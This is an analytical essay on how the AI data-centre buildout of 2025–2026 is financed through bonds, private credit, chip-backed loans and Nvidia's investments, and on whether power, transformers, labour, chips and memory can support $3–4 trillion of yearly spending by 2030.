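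Investors charge some of these borrowers much more than others. On the bonds they sold that autumn, Microsoft pays 6.15% interest, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. A company that borrowed the full $60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center would owe $3.7 billion a year in interest at Microsoft's rate and $5.2 billion at Oracle's. Oracle's finances are the most strained. Its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, and its credit rating in July was one notch above junk, The Next Web (2026) reported.

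Investment-grade companies as a group can still borrow easily. Brill says their bonds yield only about 0.8 percentage points more than government bonds, and that heavy borrowing for AI has not raised this premium. But lenders want more protection than they used to, such as faster repayment, more collateral and data centers that are already finished.

Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers, usually on terms negotiated for a single borrower. In January 2026, funds managed by Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that was spending $5.4 billion on Nvidia systems and other equipment to lease to xAI. Nvidia had invested in the Valor fund, so it supplied some of the money used to buy its own chips.

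Meta is financing its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas through private lending and joint ownership. Its 20% share of the cost is about $8 billion, and its partners are to raise the other $33 billion. In Louisiana, funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, took an 80% stake in October 2025. A company set up for the project borrowed most of the money from bond investors, led by Pimco.

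Meta's first lease there lasts only four years, with options to renew, and the short term reduces the debt-like obligation in its accounts. Lenders wouldn't make a loan of more than 20 years backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves early and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay some or all of the difference. The lenders therefore rely on Meta's credit much as its bondholders do, but they charge more interest and Meta reports less debt.

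Chip-backed loans are for companies whose credit is too weak for cheap bonds. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia H100s in 2023 and arranged another $7.5 billion in 2024. It puts the chips and the customers' contracts into a subsidiary. The customers' payments go to the lenders first, and CoreWeave can use what remains. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips. The chips might not be worth much by then, because customers are most likely to stop paying when computing is plentiful and used chips are cheap.

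Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their prices reflect how risky traders think these companies are. At the end of November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $2.3 million upfront and $500,000 a year, or $4.8 million in total if CoreWeave doesn't default in that time. The same protection cost $1.5 million for Oracle and less than $0.7 million for Nvidia. In July 2024, traders were so unworried about Oracle that a buyer of this protection received about $260,000 upfront instead of making an upfront payment.

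A company that sells shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders own less of the company afterward. Alphabet raised $85 billion in 2026 by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. That would cover about five months of Alphabet's capital spending at its third-quarter pace. Two years earlier, Alphabet was spending about $62 billion a year to buy back its own shares.

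Government funds also own part of the buildout. In October 2025, MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, agreed with BlackRock and others to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion, with money from Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's Temasek. Most of that money goes to Aligned's previous owners, who can invest it in other data centers, but the purchase itself does not add $40 billion of new ones. These funds can wait longer for a return than a bond fund can, but there are few of them, and the same funds are also investing in the AI developers.

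### Commitments that are not yet spending

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, including for equipment, inventory and energy, and another $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. The total of nearly $1.1 trillion was almost eight times the total a year earlier, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary of company filings. The summary puts Meta's total at more than $800 billion and the combined total for five companies at over $3 trillion.

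None of these commitments counts as capex yet. If Alphabet orders servers for 2028, it records capex when it receives them, and until then the order appears only in the notes to its accounts. A lease on a building still under construction works similarly. Much of the energy will never be capex, because it is a running cost.

The commitments are good evidence for the next few years of Nvidia's forecast. Spread evenly over five years, Alphabet's commitments would come to about $215 billion a year, slightly more than its capex budget for 2026, and it will surely sign more. Suppliers and landlords can also borrow against such contracts to build factories and data centers, so the orders help create the capacity needed to fill them. The commitments are weaker evidence for 2030, because the companies will have spent much of the money by then.

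These commitments also make it more expensive to overestimate demand. Alphabet has promised more than six years of operating cash flow, at its third-quarter rate of about $170 billion a year. In 2023, a hyperscaler that had overestimated demand could order less the next year. Now it would have to keep paying for equipment and power it had no customers for.

Companies can escape some of these promises by subletting buildings, delaying deliveries or paying to cancel, and a supplier that hopes for future orders will often agree. The investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft canceled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data centers in early 2025. Microsoft later turned out to need more capacity, which probably made it and its competitors more willing to sign long contracts.

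The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first tried to measure these obligations in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Its estimate covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, the seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The companies' ordinary debt was about $800 billion.

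The $3 trillion is a maximum and overstates the burden compared with debt. The Fed did not discount payments due many years from now, and a company pays on a guarantee only if the asset loses too much value. Adding up companies' commitments can also count the same demand twice. When a cloud company orders Nvidia systems and Nvidia orders the parts for them, both record a commitment, but both commitments depend on demand for the same machines. Even so, the obligations have grown faster than the debt. The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of future leases at five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

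### Nvidia as investor and guarantor

Nvidia finances some of its own customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia systems, its first large use of them. At Huang's prices, a gigawatt brings Nvidia $35–40 billion. The money goes from Nvidia to Anthropic, from Anthropic to a cloud company, and from the cloud company back to Nvidia, which records it as revenue. Nvidia has made a sale and owns valuable shares if Anthropic does well, but has in effect given away some of the chips if Anthropic fails.

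Some well-known short sellers think such deals inflate demand. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron before it collapsed, asked in 2025 why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if the demand for computing was infinite. Burry wrote that true demand from end users was tiny and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers. The International Monetary Fund warned in April 2026 that AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing, The New Arab reported.

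On the November 2025 call, Kress said the investments in Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and others were partnerships to extend the use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and to make sure every model runs well on its chips. She said Nvidia would keep investing with a "disciplined approach to cash flow management." Later that month, Nvidia replied to Burry and other critics in a memo to analysts. The company said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, that its investments were a small fraction of its sales, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. Nvidia invested about $3.7 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or 6–7% of that quarter's revenue.

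Nvidia's investments have since grown. In February 2026, it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. Together with the $10 billion for Anthropic, that is about 9% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027. But a customer can use an investment to borrow more or to attract other investors. If every dollar led to $3.50 of purchases, the maximum under the Anthropic deal, the $40 billion would support $140 billion of sales. That is about a third of the revenue expected in fiscal 2027, though the purchases would be spread over several years and OpenAI and Anthropic would have made many of them anyway.

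Burry's version of the criticism is wrong, or at least badly out of date, because customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs. The criticism is stronger for OpenAI, which still relies heavily on investors, and for the neoclouds. These buyers also have to grow fastest for data center spending to reach $3 trillion a year.

Chipmakers can help their customers pay with guarantees as well as investments. The Fed found that GPU makers often guarantee the future value of chips that a customer has pledged as collateral, according to a Chinese report, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Suppose Nvidia guarantees that a set of chips will be worth $1 billion in four years. If the customer defaults and the lenders can sell the chips for only $400 million, Nvidia owes the lenders $600 million. It would have to pay such claims just when cheap used chips were hurting its sales of new ones.

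A supplier that finances its customers can lose both the loans and the sales, as Lucent did after the telecom boom. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue, and many of them went bankrupt. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was and can afford to lose everything it has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, but losing their orders would hurt it more.

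### Who else could lose money

Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. It made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond issues outside the financial industry, up from less than 6% in 2023. An ordinary bond fund can therefore lend a good deal to AI companies without its manager deciding to invest in AI.

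The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in this financing. Owners of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds and life insurers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Fed still described the banking system as sound and resilient. It thought that the big technology companies could absorb losses from weaker partners, but that this left them more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

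Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that opaque financing arrangements can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." If one neocloud defaulted, lenders might stop financing every neocloud until they had worked out who owed what to whom. Of the 23 market contacts interviewed in September and October for the Fed's report, 87% named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from half in the spring.

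Other official warnings in 2026 were similar, though few predicted a crisis. In April the IMF judged that a slowdown in AI investment would probably have a modest effect on financial stability, and that the companies relying on circular financing would suffer most. The Bank of England said the same month that vulnerabilities in private credit and other risky lending were getting worse, and asked for further work on AI. According to AskFuzz, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that planned AI capital spending was outpacing earnings and free cash flow, and compared the optimism to the railway mania. In February the rating agency S&P had warned about AI debt and the opacity of private credit, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026).

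Private credit looks like the weakest part of the financing. The industry manages about $1.6 trillion, roughly what buyers other than the four big hyperscalers would have to spend in one year to meet Nvidia's forecast. Some of its investors are already trying to get their money out, and by April, Blue Owl, Apollo, Ares, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, mostly over worries about the quality of loans other than those to data centers. Funds short of cash have less to lend to data centers, so some neoclouds could have to stop building while customers are still waiting for machines.

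## Whether the data centers can be built

At Huang's August 2026 price of about $60 billion per gigawatt, $3–4 trillion would pay for 50–67 GW of AI data centers in a year. At $50 billion, the low end of his 2025 range, $4 trillion would pay for 80 GW. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. The world is probably adding a little over 20 GW of AI data centers in 2026, so even with all the financing they wanted, builders would have to work two to three times as fast by 2030.

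### The price of a gigawatt

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary a lot. Analysts at Bernstein put it at about $35 billion in 2025, well below Huang's figure at the time. OpenAI's Stargate program, at $500 billion for 10 GW, works out to $50 billion. Krishna of IBM used $80 billion to estimate that about 100 GW of announced plans would cost $8 trillion. Some of the difference arises because a gigawatt can mean either all the power a site draws or only the power that reaches the computers after cooling and other losses.

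| Cost per gigawatt | Basis | Capacity for $3 trillion | Capacity for $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Huang, for about five years ago | 100 GW | 133 GW |
| $35 billion | Bernstein, 2025 | 86 GW | 114 GW |
| $50 billion | Stargate, and Huang's low figure for 2025 | 60 GW | 80 GW |
| $60 billion | Huang, August 2026 | 50 GW | 67 GW |
| $80 billion | Krishna, late 2025 | 38 GW | 50 GW |
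| $105 billion | Huang's past trend, continued to 2030 | 29 GW | 38 GW |

Nvidia's products account for about $22 billion of the $30 billion increase since Huang's earliest figure, because the company's potential revenue per gigawatt has risen by that amount since Hopper, to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* estimates that a 4.25 GW campus in Ohio could bring in $150–200 billion for each generation of equipment, which works out to a similar $35–47 billion per gigawatt. Both figures come from Nvidia, which has an interest in presenting its share as large.

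Spending can grow much faster than capacity because each gigawatt of new equipment costs more. Nvidia's outlook for fiscal 2028 implies data center revenue of about $690 billion, up roughly 75%. If four-fifths of that came from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt and the rest from Blackwell at $25 billion, Nvidia would equip about 19 GW, up less than a third from about 15 GW in fiscal 2027. Vera Rubin machines do far more work per watt, so customers would still get much more computing for their money.

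Some spending also needs no new site. A server bought in 2024 and kept for six years is due for replacement in 2030, and its replacement can use the same building and grid connection. If owners refitted 10 GW that year with $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt, they would spend $400 billion. The remaining $2.6 trillion of a $3 trillion total would then pay for 43 GW of new sites instead of 50. This simplifies refits, since older buildings often need new cooling before they can hold the latest racks.

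### How much the world builds now

In February 2026 Kress said that customers had deployed nearly 9 GW of Blackwell systems, according to AllMind's transcript. That took them about a year. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue of $194 billion gives a similar result, about 8 GW at $25 billion per gigawatt.

The estimate of 15 GW for fiscal 2027 depends on a guess about the product mix. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If it brings in another $50 billion in the January quarter, it would account for a little under 2 GW of the total and Blackwell for about 13 GW.

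Google, Amazon and others also install their own chips. If these add half as much capacity as Nvidia's, the world added about 12 GW of AI capacity in 2025 and will add about 22 GW in 2026. Dividing estimated world spending of $1.2 trillion by $55 billion per gigawatt also gives about 22 GW, though the $1.2 trillion includes ordinary data centers, which cost less per gigawatt.

Annual additions of data center capacity would have to grow 23–32% a year to rise from 22 GW to 50–67 GW in 2030. Builders would add a total of 150–185 GW from 2027 through 2030. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. The property firm JLL forecast in January 2026 that the world would add nearly 100 GW of data centers of all kinds from 2026 through 2030, about half of what this path requires in those years. JLL's forecast may prove too low, as the early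 spending forecasts did, but property firms see projects years before the servers arrive.

### Electricity

If the United States kept 60% of the world's AI capacity, it would have to supply 90–110 GW of the new demand by the end of 2030. Its record electricity demand, set in July 2025, was about 760 GW.

The power stations under construction would cover only part of this. The US Energy Information Administration reported in February 2026 that developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity that year, including 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. Because solar panels and wind turbines produce much less than their maximum on average, and batteries only store power, these additions would supply an average of roughly 20 GW. That is more than the 13 GW or so that new American AI data centers need in 2026, but well below the 30–40 GW that new ones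 would need in 2030 alone, and other customers want power too.

Transmission lines generally take longer to build than power plants. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote that a data center can open within two to three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. It estimated that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data center projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 had applied to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier.

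PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, is already struggling to secure enough capacity. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In December 2025, PJM's auction for capacity from June 2027 to May 2028 fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target, even though the price reached the legal maximum. Data centers accounted for nearly all of the growth in demand since the previous auction. By the end of 2025, large customers in Texas had asked to connect more than 200 GW, over twice the state's record demand. Most of that demand will never materialize, because developers often apply in several places for one project, but the grid operator still has to study the requests.

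Developers who can't wait for the grid are building their own gas plants, but turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 83 GW of gas turbines at the end of 2025. It planned to make about 20 GW a year by the middle of 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, so filling them would take around three and a half years. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to double its output. Developers can get smaller generators sooner, but these usually cost more to run than a large power station. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity from gas on site, planned to be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

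Nuclear power will contribute little before 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, which is planned to restart in 2027. Google has agreed to buy the output of a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa, planned for 2029. Together the two reactors would supply about 1.5 GW. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements for up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power, but only by 2035.

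Existing grids may have more spare capacity than these numbers suggest, because operators build them to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that American grids could serve another 76 GW if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, making the cuts when the grid is most strained. A data center could make its cut by running on batteries or pausing a training run for some hours. The study considered generation and not the local wires, which are often the obstacle. Still, 76 GW is most of what the United States would need.

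Data center owners can also outbid almost anyone for power. A new gas plant costs perhaps $2.5 billion per gigawatt, about 4% of the cost of the data center it supplies. The data center has to earn about 23 cents a year per dollar invested, or $14 billion per gigawatt, so a year's delay would lose its owner more than the cost of several such plants. This is a good reason to think a power shortage will slow construction and make it more expensive without stopping it.

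### Transformers, electricians and neighbors

Every large site needs transformers to lower high-voltage power to a level its equipment can use. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply of large power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one, and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier booms that ended in overcapacity. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, but it will not open until 2028.

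Construction workers are scarce. More than 6,000 people worked at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. If each gigawatt needed 5,000 workers for a year, building 30–40 GW a year in the United States would require 150,000–200,000 workers. That total is manageable because the country has more than eight million construction workers, but perhaps half of the jobs would be for electricians, and filling them would take about a tenth of all the electricians in the country. An apprentice electrician takes four or five years to qualify. Associated Builders and Contractors, an industry group, estimated in January 2026 that American construction needed 349,000 additional workers that year for all projects.

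Local opposition has grown quickly. The research project Data Center Watch found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in the previous ten months combined. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland.

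A developer who fails in one county can try another, so 4.7 GW of cancellations may reduce the country's total capacity by less than that. But moving can delay a project by a year or more, and the developer may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. State legislators also proposed moratoriums on new data centers in 2026, and a statewide ban would prevent developers from moving to another county in the same state. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but can also provoke opposition. Opponents of xAI's data center in Memphis objected mainly to the pollution from its gas turbines.

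### Chips and packaging

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In January 2026 it planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for the year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that capacity for AI chips was very tight and that a new factory takes two to three years to build. A factory then needs more time to reach full output, so most of what TSMC can make in 2028 depends on decisions it made by the end of 2026.

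After making the chips, TSMC mounts the GPU and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. This was the main bottleneck for Nvidia in 2023 and 2024. Analysts estimated that TSMC could package 75,000–80,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month at the end of 2025, about twice as many as a year before, and would reach 120,000 or more by the end of 2026. Capacity would then have roughly tripled in two years, much faster growth than the forecast requires, so packaging is unlikely to limit spending in 2030. New GPUs take up more space on each wafer, offsetting some of the gain.

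TSMC's caution may limit the supply of chips more than its engineering does. A factory has to stay busy for many years to recover its cost, and TSMC's managers have seen earlier booms in chip demand collapse. If they expect data center spending to reach $2 trillion a year rather than $4 trillion, they will build enough capacity for $2 trillion, and spending can go much higher only if prices rise.

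### Memory

Memory became the tightest part of Nvidia's supply in 2026. AI systems use two kinds of DRAM, which is the working memory in nearly every computer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM chips and sits beside the GPU, while ordinary DRAM serves the CPUs. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all of the HBM and most of the ordinary DRAM.

One year of the construction in Nvidia's forecast would require about half the DRAM that the world makes in a year. The Ohio campus's 4.25 GW will hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation. At that ratio, 50–67 GW would hold 18–24 million GPUs, or roughly 250,000–330,000 Vera Rubin racks. Each rack has about 21 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of other DRAM, according to the specifications Nvidia announced in January 2026. One year's racks would therefore need 18–25 billion gigabytes, compared with world production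 of roughly 40 billion gigabytes a year.

The burden on factories is even heavier, because a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. If world DRAM output grew by 20% a year, it would double by 2030, and these racks would still take up roughly a third to nearly half of the industry's capacity. That is physically possible, but makers of phones, laptops and cars would have to pay much more for memory or use less of it.

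Such a shortage had already begun by the start of 2026. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90% or more in the first quarter. Micron said in December 2025 that it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. It aimed to produce the first wafers at a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, while Samsung planned to open its next large plant in South Korea in 2028. The shortage is therefore unlikely to ease much before 2028.

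On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 75% to 71–72% in the January quarter. It expects a margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028, once its own price increases take effect. So Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost of the shortage and passing part on to its customers.

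### What Nvidia has ordered

Nvidia's supply commitments, its contracts to buy components and manufacturing capacity, have grown almost eightfold in a year.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first figure comes from NVIDIA's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*, and the next two come from its August 2026 commentary. Shilov and secwatch.observer both report the $390 billion figure.

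In August, NVIDIA attributed the increase to $279 billion primarily to memory. According to its schedule, $92 billion of that was due in the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. Only $12 billion was for later years, so as of August, the agreements that Kerravala describes as running to the end of the decade involved very little money for those years.

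The commitments cover much of what Nvidia expects to sell. At the margins it forecasts, products worth $740 billion in fiscal 2028 would cost a little over $200 billion to make. After the January quarter's needs are met, the rest of the $390 billion would last about 20 months at that rate. Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, which raise the value of a contract for the same number of chips.

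Even so, Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the shortfall for the following year at roughly $100 billion, or about 2.5 GW of systems at $40 billion per gigawatt. He also argued that Nvidia's financial power was adding to shortages across the industry. A supplier that reserves memory years ahead to secure its own growth leaves less for its competitors.

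### Sites that were not ready

Nvidia has also begun to secure buildings, which a chip company would not normally do. In the August commentary, it called securing "land, power and shell" the next critical phase of the buildout. A shell is a data center building without its computers. Nvidia had signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. For the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will use, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations under 20-year leases. The guarantees take effect in phases as data centers become ready, starting in fiscal 2029, about two years after the agreement. Huang said that such sites are often two or three years away. Nvidia would have little reason to take on this much risk if its customers could easily find space for their machines.

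Fitzgerald reported in October that late deliveries had led Microsoft to cut capital spending by $5 billion. The delays also point to a shortage of finished sites, but the cut is only 3% of Microsoft's budget, less than the cost of 0.1 GW of data center capacity. If the late capacity was on finance leases, the spending has probably just moved to a later period. Microsoft did not say whether power, equipment or labor caused the delay.

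CoreWeave had a much larger delay a year earlier. In November 2025 it cut its capex forecast for that year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion after a developer fell behind schedule on a data center, though customers still wanted the capacity. One late building can remove a large part of a year's spending for a specialist cloud company with few sites.

The neoclouds as a group have nevertheless been on course to more than double their capacity during 2026. Several started as bitcoin miners or took over mining sites, which already had large grid connections. Their growth shows that companies can install AI systems quickly where power is available, but the number of old bitcoin mines they can convert is limited.

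### Less capacity or higher prices

Shortages of power and chips could delay spending of $3–4 trillion a year until after 2030. If builders could complete only 35 GW that year, spending at Huang's current price per gigawatt would be $2.1 trillion, even if buyers wanted to spend more. Buyers would probably spend the rest later, as long as customers still wanted the capacity when the power and chips became available.

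But the forecast is in dollars, and shortages raise prices. The next table shows how much a gigawatt would have to cost for spending to reach the forecast with different amounts of construction.

| Capacity built in 2030 | Cost per GW for $3 trillion | Yearly rise from $60 billion | Cost per GW for $4 trillion | Yearly rise from $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | $120 billion | 19% | $160 billion | 28% |
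| 35 GW | $86 billion | 9% | $114 billion | 17% |
| 50 GW | $60 billion | None | $80 billion | 7% |

If Huang's figures are right, the cost per gigawatt rose by about 15% a year over the five years before August 2026. If it rises by just 9% a year through 2030, 35 GW will cost $3 trillion, and building that much would require construction to grow by only about 12% a year from its 2026 level. The bottom of Nvidia's range is therefore much easier to reach physically than the figure of 50 GW suggests. The same isn't true of the top, which would require either very fast construction or a large further increase in the cost per gigawatt.

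A data center owner can earn back the higher price of an Nvidia rack that produces many more tokens, but gets nothing extra when the same memory chip doubles in price. At $86 billion per gigawatt, an owner needs about $20 billion of revenue a year instead of $14 billion. Customers may pay that during a shortage because they have no alternative, but the owner will later compete against people who paid less for their equipment. If spending reached the forecast mainly because memory was expensive, that would be little evidence of how useful AI had become.

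### Which shortage comes first

In November 2025, VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call listed power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints, without ranking them. That same month, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. By August 2026, Nvidia could not make enough systems for its customers. If a shortage of sites had been the tighter limit across the market, Nvidia would have had trouble delivering the systems it made, though customers sometimes order machines before they know where to put them.

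The supply of memory and TSMC's most advanced chips is probably the first limit on world data center spending through 2027. This limit should ease as new factories open in 2027 and 2028. Electricity is likely to become the tighter limit after that, particularly in the United States, because the equipment and lines that deliver it take longest to build.

| What a site opening in mid-2030 needs | Lead time | Latest start |
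|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | Mid-2022 to mid-2026 |
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova | About 3.5 years | End of 2026 |
| New chip or memory factory | 2–4 years | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
| Land, power and building | 2–3 years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years | Start of 2028 |

A data center that opens in 2030 and needs a new long-distance power line will have one by then only if someone has already started on it. The others will have to use spare capacity on existing grids or generate their own power. China has less trouble with electricity, having added more than 400 GW of solar and wind power in 2025 alone, but American export controls limit its access to the best chips.

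By 2028 investors should be able to tell which limit matters most. If memory prices have fallen, Nvidia's unsold inventory is growing and cloud companies still have customers waiting, the main limit is now power and buildings. If finished buildings are empty for lack of servers, the main limit is still chips or memory. Falling memory prices and GPU rents, together with growing inventory, would suggest that supply had caught up with demand, which would be worse for the forecast than any shortage.

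The capacity added in 2028 will also show how much the forecast depends on the cost of a gigawatt. To reach 50 GW a year in 2030 at steady growth, the world would have to add about 33 GW in 2028. If it adds less than about 28 GW, construction will be on course for less than 35 GW in 2030, and spending will reach $3 trillion that year only if a gigawatt costs more than $86 billion.
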